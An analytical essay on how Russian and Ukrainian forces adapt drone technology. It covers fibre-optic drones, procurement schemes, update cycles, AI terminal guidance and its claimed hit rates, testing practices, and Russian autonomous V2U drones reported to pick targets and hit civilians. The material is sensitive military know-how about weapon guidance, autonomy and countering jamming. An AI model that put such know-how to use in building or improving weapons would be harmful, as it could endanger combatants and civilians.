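Molloy writes that Ukrainians replicated the Russian fiber-optic drone a week after Beskrestnov's report. But according to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, Kyiv at first thought such drones unnecessary, and changed its mind as jamming got better at stopping ordinary ones. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (August 2025) described Ukraine as racing to catch up, and said brigades such as Azov and Khartiia were now deploying the drones. The Moscow Times' *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (2026) reported that the technology had let Russia regain the upper hand in the drone war, while Ukraine was presenting its own spool design, the Silkworm, and still organising production.

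Ukraine therefore took a week to produce a working copy, up to 17 months to get the drones into use by well-known brigades, and about two years to establish a domestic supply of spools. People can cite this case to argue either that Ukraine adapts in days or that it lost more than a year.

Russia introduced fibre-optic drones gradually. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told RBC-Ukraine that they made up about 15–20% of Russian FPVs. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv, quoted by the Institute for the Study of War, said the Russians there still relied largely on radio control because they lacked trained operators.

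Molloy's evidence runs to June 2026, when soldiers were still stopping fibre-optic drones by physical means, such as nets and shotguns. In the woods of Kursk, pilots had to fly slowly to keep the cable from snagging, which gave defenders time to shoot. The weight of the cable spool also reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry. Meanwhile, radio drones gained AI terminal guidance to counter jamming.

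Russia kept using the new drone despite breakages. Alexey Chadaev, who heads the company that makes the Prince Vandal, said that after almost 1,000 uses there were one or two breaks per ten launches. He has an incentive to understate the problem, so the true rate may be higher. Still, losing one or two flights in ten is better than losing the many more that jammers would stop. This supports (Working changes) and (Tolerable harm), at least for a weapon this cheap.

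### Workshops, makers and buyers

One of Molloy's interviewees told her that almost no drone flies in its original configuration. Every brigade or unit has a technical team that takes drones apart and rebuilds them, partly to make up for slow procurement. A drone often arrives six months after it was ordered, and by then conditions at the front have changed.

The workshops can also turn to many small firms. Molloy counts seven Ukrainian drone makers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2025. Troops ask the firms directly for a different camera or quieter propellers and may see a prototype within weeks. With so many firms trying different radios, a new Russian jammer is unlikely to defeat all of their drones at once.

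Two government schemes help fund this arrangement. Brave1, a defence technology platform founded in 2023, awarded 750 grants worth about $86 million in its first two years, an average of roughly $115,000 each. CEPA compares the state to a venture investor that funds many companies and lets performance in battle determine which ones succeed. Since 2025, units have also been able to choose their own equipment on an online marketplace. They earn points by submitting verified footage of strikes and spend them on drones. A maker whose drones stop working should lose customers much sooner than it would under a multi-year contract.

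This is a quick way to find out what works, but it records successes better than failures. The scheme rewards hits, so a drone that loses its link and crashes earns nothing, and the maker learns why it failed only if the crew reports it. Successful units can also buy better drones, which earn them more points, so here too a unit's success may cause its fast adaptation rather than result from it.

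Variety also causes problems. CEPA notes that Ukraine's many workshops have left it without the standardisation that an alliance of several armies would need. Ukrainian jammers sometimes bring down Ukrainian drones, and one of Molloy's interviewees jokes that friendly electronic warfare is worse than the enemy's.

How fast a change can go depends mostly on what has to change:

- **Days.** A crew or workshop can alter settings and software, for example by moving to another frequency that the drone's radio already supports.
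- **Weeks.** A new radio, antenna or camera needs parts and somebody to fit them. Molloy puts hardware changes under Brave1 at every two to four weeks, and major modifications to long-range drones at four to six.
- **Months or years.** New factories and newly trained crews take longest. Ukraine had to build up fibre production from nothing in 2024–25. Basic pilot training takes about 30 days, and real competence takes longer.

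Workshops near the front can do little about the slowest of these. Molloy describes an almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors and processors.

These accounts attribute Ukraine's delay with fibre-optic drones to the price of the spool, the lack of factories and Kyiv's early belief that it did not need such drones. None attributes it to testing, which counts somewhat against (Bottleneck). Molloy does complain about slow rules, but she is describing Australia, where she says it can take months of administration to authorise a single drone flight. Cutting that paperwork would let Australian units test more.

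### What "a few weeks" measures

People who say that the cycle at the front lasts days, weeks or months are often timing different things. Axe's article for CEPA quotes the estimates below from Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, and David Kirichenko, a war correspondent. The other estimates come from Molloy. Artem Moroz works for Brave1.

| Estimate | What it refers to |
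|---|---|
| A couple of days | Russia shutting down one Ukrainian frequency |
| Two to four weeks | A hardware change under Brave1 |
| 30 to 40 days | The usual rhythm of new capabilities and countermeasures |
| Two weeks to three months | New drones and new defences on both sides (Bendett) |
| A few months, at times a few weeks | A change and its countermeasure (Kirichenko) |
| Three to six months | How long the most advanced technology lasts (Moroz) |

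In the earlier formula, the couple of days and Moroz's three to six months are countermeasure lags, while the two to four weeks is an update cycle. Kirichenko's figure seems to include both, which makes it hard to use in the formula. If a full cycle lasts twelve weeks, a side could have its edge for two weeks (17% of the time) or ten (83%).

A crew's speed also depends on the fix it needs. Suppose the Russians take two days to jam a new frequency. If the crew can switch to another in one day, it has an edge 67% of the time. If it needs a new radio that takes four weeks to arrive, its share of time with an edge falls to 7%.

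Axe gives two different figures for the length of the cycle. He says that analysts put it at just a few weeks, and later that the war evolves twelve times faster than the three- or four-year American cycle, which would be three to four months. Molloy proposes a "24-6-6" cycle, with tactical changes every day, hardware and software upgrades every six weeks and full updates every six months. She offers it as advice to Australia, so it doesn't show how fast Ukraine adapts.

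None of these estimates compares the speed of the two armies. Bendett gives a single range for both. Molloy interviewed only Ukrainian and Australian citizens, so her evidence on Russian speed comes from Russia's opponents and outside observers. Many of the Ukrainians were operators or makers. They know the work first-hand, but they may remember the fastest countermeasures best, and the makers have an interest in appearing quick.

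Her study also takes many of its numbers from officials and news reports, and these numbers are not always consistent. She attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to drones in one passage and the majority to artillery in another. Her interviews are good evidence of how units and makers work together, but weaker evidence of how long anything takes.

### Thermal cameras after the fog at Pokrovsk

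One change from late 2025 shows how hard it is to measure the effect of an adaptation, even in a seemingly simple case. Most Ukrainian drones then carried daylight cameras, which work poorly in fog. According to Axe, Russian forces had been advancing mostly on foot to avoid the drones, but in October they began sending vehicles forward in fog. In early November they broke through around Pokrovsk, a fortified city in the Donetsk region.

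Shortly afterwards, Ukrainian units began to replace the daylight cameras on a significant share of their small drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat and can see through the fog. Thermal cameras were already in use on night reconnaissance drones, so the units only had to swap parts, a kind of change that takes weeks.

Axe credits the cameras with ending the Russian advantage. According to the Institute for the Study of War figures he cites, average Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to four by the end of the year. If he is right, the update cycle took about four weeks from the breakthrough to the first sign of an effect and about eight to the full effect, which is close to Molloy's figures for hardware.

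The dates fit his explanation as well as others. The fog may have cleared, or Russian units may have been worn out, since Axe also reports 35,000 Russians killed or wounded in December. The advance may also have slowed once Pokrovsk's defences had given way. Axe gives no week-by-week count of drones with thermal cameras, and no hit rates in fog before and after the change.

A better test would compare how much ground Russian vehicles gained on foggy and clear days. They gained more in fog in November, and if the cameras made the difference, that advantage should have disappeared by late December. Even if the cameras worked as well as Axe believes, they came too late to prevent the breakthrough at Pokrovsk, which he says hastened the collapse of the city's defences.

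## AI guidance on drones in Ukraine

Drones with terminal guidance still use a radio link, unlike those controlled through a fibre-optic cable, but they can finish an attack if the link is lost. Software tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, so a jammer close to the target often takes effect too late. Ukrainians call this last-mile navigation.

AI guidance is harder to check than a control cable. The pilot notices at once when a cable breaks. But a trained model can fly the drone smoothly into the wrong object, and the pilot may never find out because the video feed has often cut out by then.

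### What the software does and what people decide

The fullest description of this guidance is in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed her how its guidance module works. The pilot finds a moving truck in the drone's video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One program then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone.

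People use "AI guidance" for at least three different things, and evidence about one often gets quoted as if it applied to another:

- **Target lock.** The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target and confirms it. The software only keeps hold of that object and steers towards it. With some modules the pilot can still nudge the drone while the link lasts.
- **Target recognition.** The software marks objects that look like tanks, trucks or people, and the pilot chooses among them.
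- **Autonomous search.** A person chooses an area and launches the drone. The software looks for targets there and picks one.

With target lock and target recognition, a person decides what to attack. With autonomous search, a person decides only where and when to look.

Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, A1, says that Ukraine keeps a "human in the loop", meaning that AI recommends and a person decides. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), a June interview, he allows an exception for a gun turret, which could fire by itself if the enemy is coming from a known direction and commanders are certain that no friendly troops are there. If civilians may be present, he says, the problem becomes how to manage the risk.

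Some Ukrainian drones may already go further than that. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". If nobody confirms each target before the strike, this is autonomous search. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, concluded in August that drone autonomy still requires significant pilot involvement. Both accounts could be right if they describe different drones.

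### From combat video to a new model

Suppose Russian crews start hiding their trucks under a new kind of camouflage, and the software stops recognising them. Drones film the camouflaged trucks, and people draw a box around each truck in the video and label it, producing annotated frames. Engineers train the model on these frames and check it against video they left out of the training. They load the new model onto the modules, units fly with it, and their drones bring back more video.

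According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets because these run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. Some companies collect their own combat video or take pictures from social media. The government has tried to increase the supply of training data. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine grants partners access to battlefield data for AI training* (2026) reported on 12 March that foreign partners could now train their models on Ukrainian combat data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, describes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, which developers train on without direct access to the military's databases.

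More than 100 Ukrainian companies also use a platform called Brave1 Dataroom, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The American company Palantir helped build it. Its first datasets showed airborne targets, such as the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. This is a sensible place to start, because there are far fewer harmless objects that software could confuse with a Shahed in the night sky than with a truck on a road.

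A1 dates from March 2026 and has British government support. According to the ministry's *Defense AI Center “A1”*, the center's tasks include common data standards and simulated environments where developers can test software before units get it.

A new model may take days to train, but AI guidance has spread through the Russian and Ukrainian armies much more slowly. The Ukrainian company ZIR needs several weeks to a month to fit its guidance module to each new type of drone. Russia introduced a drone with machine vision in the second half of 2023, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated theirs in March 2024. Ukraine made its first large purchase of AI-enhanced drones in 2024. It bought 10,000, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it bought that year.

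### How often guided drones hit

Most claims about the benefit of terminal guidance go back to one set of numbers in the CSIS report:

| Success rate | Who gave the figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | Front-line drone operators | Most missions with small FPV drones, without guidance |
| 30–50% | Front-line drone operators | Highly skilled pilots, without guidance |
| 10–20%, rising to 70–80% | People in Ukrainian military organisations and companies | Attacks without and with autonomous navigation |

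These figures are estimates from interviews, and no published trial supports them. The operators had no obvious reason to understate their own success, but the companies that sell the modules and military organisations that want money for AI have a reason to favour high numbers. Several interviewees agreed on the 70–80% figure, which is mildly reassuring, though people in the same small industry may have heard it from each other.

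The gain from AI guidance depends on the pilot's hit rate without it. CSIS says it makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20% to 70–80%. A rise from 10% to the same level would be seven- or eightfold. A skilled pilot who already hits 30–50% of the time would improve by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per launch or per lock. Suppose units launch 100 guided drones and lose 60 before a pilot can lock on to a target. If 75% of the other 40 hit, the success rate is 75% per lock but only 30% per launch. CSIS says that one or two drones now do what used to take eight or nine, which suggests that it is measuring per launch. However, a 12% success rate already implies about eight drones per hit, and 75% implies 1.3, so the drone counts may just restate the percentages. A hit may also do less damage when software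 guides the drone, because the software aims for the vehicle as a whole. It may only disable a tank that a good pilot would have destroyed by aiming at a weak spot.

These doubts hardly matter to a buyer. At a 12% success rate without guidance, a $400 drone costs about $3,300 in drones per hit. Adding a $100 module, the top of The Fourth Law's price range, lowers the cost per hit as long as the success rate rises above 15%. The module would therefore pay for itself many times over even if the true rate with guidance were 40%. The best pilots would benefit less, since someone who already hits 40% of the time would need to reach 50% to break even. But operators can learn to use guidance in a day or less, and Ukraine has many more average pilots than excellent ones.

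The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on tactical drones. He said guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but small drones had trouble with moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 m away. Three months earlier, CSIS had put the average recognition range in combat at 1 km, and manufacturers had told it that the widely used VGI-9 module could strike vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. The first manufacturer's account deserves some weight because he had little to gain by criticising a technology he was trying to sell.

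Units' choices also give reason to doubt that a $100 module raised the success rate from 15% to 75%. If it did, one would expect units to want it on nearly every drone, but in mid-2025 a Ukrainian company commander said that Ukrainian forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones instead. Shortages of modules or digital cameras might explain part of this, but probably not all of it.

Independent figures from 2026 are hard to find. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* calls the effect of AI "measurable", but its hit rates come from the 2025 interviews. The ministry says a company in its Brave1 programme has automated 95% of the process of intercepting a Shahed. LB.ua changed this to 95% of interceptions. Neither version is a hit rate, and an interceptor that automates 95% of the process could still miss.

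When the interviewer asked Tsvyok how A1 would measure what AI contributes, he said the centre was still working on this with the units concerned, more than two years after Ukraine first demonstrated the technology. Until A1 has a way to measure this, engineers can release a new model every month without knowing whether it hits more often than the last one.

### What Ukrainians check before release

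The army must accept a module into service before buying it in large numbers. By early 2025 Ukraine was "codifying" guidance modules, which means listing them as separate products in line with NATO standards, and writing guidelines for their use. CSIS describes this as a way to speed up purchases. Codification does not in itself show how often a module hits its target, or how it behaves when a tractor drives past a tank it is tracking.

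Makers also run their own tests, some of them limited. ZIR tested its navigation without satellites by flying a drone three miles on a range and back. That flight shows that the method can work, but not how often it does.

The most complete sequence of tests is for the V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft made by the American company Shield AI, which described the tests to CSIS. The company sent Ukraine a small batch for testing in early summer 2024. Later that year the aircraft flew on a range against seven powerful jammers at once. A Ukrainian unit then flew it on a real mission, 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery for rocket artillery to strike. Ukraine afterwards ordered more than 200 Shield AI drones. The range flight amounted to a developmental test and the mission to a very small operational one, and both fitted into a few months. Here too, testing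 was not the bottleneck, since the company could build only 120 aircraft a year and would need about 20 months to fill the order.

An earlier American drone, Skydio's X2, shows why the tests had to include jammers. Skydio designed it to requirements that the US military had set in the early 2010s, when it was fighting enemies with little jamming equipment. In 2022, Russian jammers cut the X2's links, which damaged Skydio's reputation with Ukrainian forces. More testing against the old requirements would not have helped, because they did not account for an enemy with that much jamming equipment. Skydio's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times in two years while they developed the next model.

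Ukrainians learn much of the rest in combat. LB.ua and the ministry both report that military units test A1's tools themselves, which brings in real users early. But the units that judge the tools are those keen enough to volunteer, and Tsvyok says many of them have their own research teams, so an ordinary brigade might do worse with the same tools.

### Russian drones and wrong targets

The Lancet, a Russian attack drone, was the first in the war to use machine vision, but it had trouble holding its targets. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Its maker, ZALA Aero, has since claimed better recognition and hits on fast-moving targets, including a Ukrainian naval drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists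 consulted about the naval strike thought from the footage that a person had steered the drone all the way. Both sides have reason to be biased, since ZALA wants to sell Lancets and Ukrainians may prefer to think that Russian AI works badly. However, a Lancet operator described switching on an aid that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach.

The Molniya is much simpler. Volunteers designed it in garages as a cheap substitute for the Lancet, and reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. An operator picks the target, and the software tracks whatever stands out and moves at that spot, without classifying it. In September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. Bondar says that every mass-produced version now has basic guidance. So by late 2025 the judgement that nobody was using this technology at scale was out of date for target lock, at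 least on the Russian side. The launch figures don't show how many drones hit their targets.

Bondar argues that Russia pays for mass production only after a design has proved effective in combat. The Molniya fits this description, but people are more likely to remember successful designs than failed ones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a production centre that the Russian defence ministry set up in occupied Donetsk in late 2023 reportedly made cheap, ineffective drones that were vulnerable to Ukrainian jamming.

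Russia's V2U drone is the clearest case of autonomous search. Ukrainian specialists examining captured V2Us found mobile-network modems in those from June and July 2025, but no communication equipment in those from October and November. Without it, no operator can choose the target or call off the attack. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

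She also cites a report from May 2025 that seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. She takes this as a decision by the drones' software. She may be right, since a report from that month said that such drones needed no operator to approve the final strike. But drones captured a month or two later still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. At about that time, the Institute for the Study of War reports, Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day in "test configurations" of two to six. Russia was therefore testing the software's target selection in real attacks.

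### Is combat the best test?

Many people in Ukraine's drone industry would say that combat is the best test, and they have a good case. Test ranges can't reproduce an enemy who changes his jamming in response to the previous day's fighting. Combat also has the tired crews, bad weather and damaged equipment that operational tests try to imitate. The X2 met its written requirements but failed in its first war. For a target lock on a tank, where a failure usually means one lost drone, (Working changes) and (Tolerable harm) both look reasonable. A few hundred launches will show roughly whether a module is any good.

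But a test also needs a record of what happened, and combat records are worst when the radio link fails, which is when terminal guidance matters most. The pilot usually loses video along with the link. Unless another drone is watching, the unit may know only that the drone did not return, which is also true after a hit. The training data is therefore also likely to contain little video of failed attacks.

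Crews have little reason to fill the gap, since the scheme awards points only for verified strikes. Manufacturers complain that soldiers are sometimes reluctant to share data because they don't know whether they are allowed to. Tsvyok says soldiers who act within their duties and access rights need not worry, but this may not reassure those who are unsure what their access rights are.

Combat also rarely provides a fair comparison, because the best units may get the modules first. A crew could instead use guidance on alternate missions, chosen in advance, and record every result. Over a few hundred flights, this would probably test the 70–80% figure better than any number of interviews. Crews might reasonably refuse to leave the guidance off when a tank is approaching, but they could still run the test on less urgent missions.

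Mistakes about people leave even less data. ZIR's software can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but both armies drive civilian vehicles, so the type of vehicle does not show who is inside. If a guided drone hits a van far behind Russian lines, Ukrainian investigators cannot inspect the site. The unit may well record a destroyed vehicle, and the frame may even enter the training data as a good example. In UNN's September 2026 article *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert warned that if a drone were sent 200 km on its own, an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians. The best-documented targeting mistakes are Russian, but that is weak evidence that Ukrainian guidance makes fewer, since neither army has much reason to publicise its own.

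The V2U is an extreme case of this problem. A drone without a modem sends nothing back, and the attack destroys whatever the drone recorded. A reconnaissance version carries no warhead and lands by parachute. If the Russian developers ran the targeting software on that version, they could see what it would have attacked without attacking anyone. For the armed version, the best evidence of what went wrong is in the wreckage, and Ukrainians collect most of it.

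## Whether faster adaptation has decided the war in Ukraine

A better drone helps a country win its war only if it helps the army take or hold ground, lose fewer people, or advance the country's war aims. By early December 2026 the two armies had been adapting to each other for almost five years, and neither country had achieved its aims. Russia held about 19% of Ukraine, much of it in Crimea and the parts of the Donbas that pro-Russian separatists controlled before 2022.

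After a round of peace talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, a Ukrainian delegate, Davyd Arakhamia, told reporters that the sides could reach a resolution before the end of the year (Meduza, *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal*, 2026). Two weeks later, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there was no date for the next round (Report, *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas*, 2026). *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) describes Ukraine and its partners preparing for that round on 4 December. By then, Russian forces had struck Kyiv and other cities in daytime on three consecutive days (Bern, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*, 2026).

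So nobody's speed had decided the war. It may still have moved the front.

### The front line and the drone supply

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) maps who controls which ground. The news agency AFP used its data to calculate monthly totals, which Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* reports. CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine* measured the pace of advance in the failed Ukrainian offensive of 2023. The drone counts come from Molloy and Bondar, and from Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, published in 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

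| Period | On the ground | Ukrainian drones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | about 5,000 made | Molloy |
| Summer 2023 | Ukraine advances about 90 m a day in the south at its fastest | | CSIS |
| 2024 | Russia takes hundreds of km² a month | nearly 2 million bought | Arab News; Bondar |
| 2025 | Russia takes hundreds of km² a month | 4 to 4.5 million made | Arab News; Horowitz and colleagues; Molloy |
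| February 2026 | Ukraine retakes about 200 km² in five days | | Horowitz and colleagues |
| May–November 2026 | Russia takes about 10.5 km² a month | 5 to 6 million expected for the year | Arab News; Horowitz and colleagues |

At 10.5 km² a month, Russia would need nearly 50 years to take another 1% of Ukraine. Its advance had all but stopped.

Sources disagree about whether Russia gained or lost ground in November. AFP reports a gain of just under 20 km², after small losses in the previous two months. Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) gives ISW's figures, in which Russian forces took or consolidated 196.51 km², Ukrainian forces retook or cleared 214.21 km², and Russia had a net gain of 19.89 km². But the first two figures imply a net Russian loss of 17.7 km². Adding the areas that Russian soldiers had infiltrated but did not yet control raises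 the Russian figure to 232.25 km², which brings the net change close to ISW's. So whether Russia gained or lost ground may depend on whether one counts these areas. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), the analyst Ivan Torres's newsletter, Jomini of the West, counted the last week of November as Russia's sixth weekly net loss in a row.

Growth in Ukraine's drone supply matches changes on the ground less closely than one might expect. Ukraine roughly doubled its supply between 2024 and 2025, yet Russia kept taking hundreds of square kilometres a month. The advance stalled in 2026, when drone output was on course to grow by only a quarter to a half. The earlier drones may have taken time to have their full effect. If not, and if drones did stall the advance, the reason was where they flew and what they hit.

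### How Ukrainian drones may have stopped the advance

Horowitz and colleagues, who all used to work at the Pentagon, argue that this happened when Ukraine began hitting large numbers of targets 30 to 100 km behind the front, including Russian radars and jammers. With fewer of those working, more drones got through to supply roads and command posts. Some roads that the Russians had used since 2022 became impassable. Russian units had to spread out, knew less about what was in front of them, and received less of what they needed to attack.

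GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026) compares the result to battlefield air interdiction, in which an air force cuts an army off from its supplies, but with cheap drones instead of bombers. *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) also credits drones at all ranges with changing the war's momentum.

Events in the autumn strengthened their case. On 1 November ISW judged that Russia had lost the initiative across the front as a whole, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). Torres put the probability that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength at 80–95%. Forcing Russia to stop would support the claim that the faster side wins, and Ukraine came closer to doing so in 2026 than at any time since 2022.

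In November 2026 Russian commanders again sent more vehicles forward in autumn weather, as they had in the fog at Pokrovsk, but this time they gained little. This is consistent with thermal cameras having closed the gap, though a weaker Russian army would have produced the same result.

People also cite casualties. Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75–85% of front-line casualties to drones, and Zagorodnyuk says that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel and inflict over 80% of enemy casualties. Zagorodnyuk's figures would mean that a soldier in a drone unit causes 16 times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere. But the other 80% of personnel includes drivers, medics and the infantry who hold the positions that drone crews fly from.

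Each weapon's share of casualties is weak evidence about speed. In 2023 some people believed that artillery caused 80–90% of casualties. If that estimate and the later one for drones are both roughly right, drones replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties within three years, but the shares don't show how much the total number of casualties rose.

The Ukrainian General Staff claims that Russia lost 68,104 soldiers killed or seriously wounded in November 2026, the most in any month of the war. Journalists repeated ISW's calculation of 3,424 losses for each square kilometre of net gain. Dividing instead by the 196.51 km² that Russian forces took or consolidated gives about 350, which is a better measure of the losses from attacking. Both figures depend on the Ukrainian claim.

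It is harder to say whether faster adaptation saved Ukrainian lives, because neither government publishes a regular count of its own losses. Zagorodnyuk quotes a Ukrainian motto, "Let the robots fight", and ground robots now carry supplies that soldiers used to carry. But people in the cities faced more danger as Russian air attacks grew and Ukraine's stock of Patriot interceptors shrank.

Ukraine came nearest to a decisive advantage at sea. Its uncrewed boats helped push Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol, and longer-range boats then struck Russian ships at Novorossiysk, where the fleet had gone for safety. With the warships staying in port, Ukraine could export grain by sea, which its economy depends on. That comes close to settling a campaign, but the boats were not the only cause. Ukrainian anti-ship missiles sank the cruiser Moskva in 2022, though Horowitz and colleagues write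 that an uncrewed boat did. Turkey had also closed the straits to warships, so Russia could not send replacements from other seas.

The boats had faults too. Electronic warfare sent one of them off course, and it exploded in a port in Romania, a NATO member that was not at war. Such an error is harder to reconcile with (Tolerable harm) than a $400 drone missing a truck.

Even the paper that makes this case claims less than its title suggests. It calls the gains small, describes a "narrow but real window of opportunity", and says that Ukraine's progress may not change the probability of a settlement.

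### Inventing, copying and producing

People who call one side faster may mean that it invents things first, copies them quickly, or makes many of them. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of War Is Now*, an opinion piece, gives the advantage to the side that can "iterate fastest, produce at scale" and absorb new doctrine. It treats these abilities as if they always went together, though in this war they often did not.

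Long-range attack drones show most clearly that the army that gains most from a weapon can be one that did not invent it but can build it in quantity. Iran, which was not fighting in the war, developed the Shahed. Russia started launching it at Ukraine in late 2022, then built its own version, the Geran, and kept improving its navigation and payload. By April 2026, Zagorodnyuk writes, Russia had sent almost 1,000 long-range drones in a single night.

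Ukraine was faster to prototype fibre-optic drones, but Russia was faster to get them to the front in large numbers. Ukraine did all three with naval drones, which is also where it did best.

Quantity can matter more than a head start. Suppose, with invented figures, that one side fields a new drone and makes 1,000 a month, and three months later its opponent starts making a copy at 10,000 a month. About ten days after it starts copying, the opponent has made more in total. The inventor keeps only what it gained in those three months, which may be very little if its factories were slow. Copying is most useful when a weapon stays hard to counter, as fibre-optic drones did, and there is little point in copying a radio frequency that works for only three weeks.

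Russia lagged in small drones at first and then adapted, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. Ukraine relies on hundreds of firms, and on brigades that share good ideas through personal contacts and messaging groups. In Russia, by contrast, the state picks designs, orders them in bulk and distributes them. It created the Rubikon drone units, which hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles, and then a separate Unmanned Systems Force. The Irregular Warfare Center cites Ukraine's commander-in-chief as saying that Russia planned for this force to have 165,000 people by the end of 2026.

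The Ukrainian method should be better at finding ideas, and the Russian method at getting a good idea to everyone. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* gives some support to the second claim. It cites tactical leaders who said Russia had moved marginally ahead in tactical adaptation, partly because it recorded improved methods and distributed them along the whole front. One of those methods needed no new machines. Called "1,000 bites" by Ukrainian commanders, it sends small teams through gaps in the Ukrainian line to look for headquarters and drone control posts.

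Russia's lead in the drone war was temporary. *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (Kirichenko, 2025) put Russia in front on 4 December 2025. Less than six months later, *From Moscow to Crimea, Ukraine is winning the drone war against Russia* (Kirichenko, 2026) put Ukraine in front, after a large drone attack that reportedly halted Moscow's oil refinery for a time. An editor may have sharpened the titles, but both articles are by the same observer of the same war, so the change is not just a difference between two people's standards.

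### Biddle, Calcara and the drone revolution

The argument about speed is part of an older one about whether technology decides wars at all. Zagorodnyuk thinks that Ukraine is going through a revolution in military affairs, meaning that new weapons have made established ways of fighting unreliable, so armies that keep to them become "decisively noncompetitive". Western armies assumed that an air force could clear the sky and that ground troops could then move. In Ukraine, an army might keep enemy jets out of the upper airspace without stopping drones that fly a hundred metres above the ground. These drones see and hit almost anything that gathers in numbers, so large attacks fail before they start.

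Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that how armies use their weapons matters more than which weapons they have. In an opinion piece, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, August 2023), he compared losses in Ukraine with those of earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943, and the British lost 98% of theirs in four days at Amiens in 1918. Few people took either loss as proof that tanks were obsolete. He also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones to find its targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He thinks soldiers made the new weapons less deadly by spreading out, taking cover and hiding.

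The rise from three to eight is nearly threefold, which is larger than Biddle makes it sound. The figure of eight also relies on Ukrainian claims about Russian casualties. If the true number of casualties were half as large, the rate would be four, and his argument would be stronger. The greater weakness is that he was writing before small attack drones had become the main cause of death at the front.

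Biddle's account of the 2023 offensive has held up better. In *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, he argues that for more than a century attackers have broken through only when the defence was shallow, badly prepared or poorly supplied, or when the defenders did not want to fight. Russian forces around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022 fitted that description. By late spring 2023 they had built deep defences, and the Ukrainian attack stalled. Some Russian minefields grew from 120 to 500 metres deep. At Ukraine's best average pace of 90 metres a day, the time needed to cross them rose from about a day and a half to five and a half days. These deeper defences used an old weapon, the mine, yet were one of the most effective adaptations of the war.

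*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar view with a different argument. It draws on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and treats air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders. Drones are vulnerable to air defences, need expensive equipment and trained operators, and can fail against an enemy who hides well. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) limits the argument to large drones such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2. That limit matters in Ukraine because an opponent can end the threat from a few TB2s by shooting them down, but cannot do the same to four million FPVs. The argument about hiding still applies well to FPVs, since both armies now move in fog, at night and under trees.

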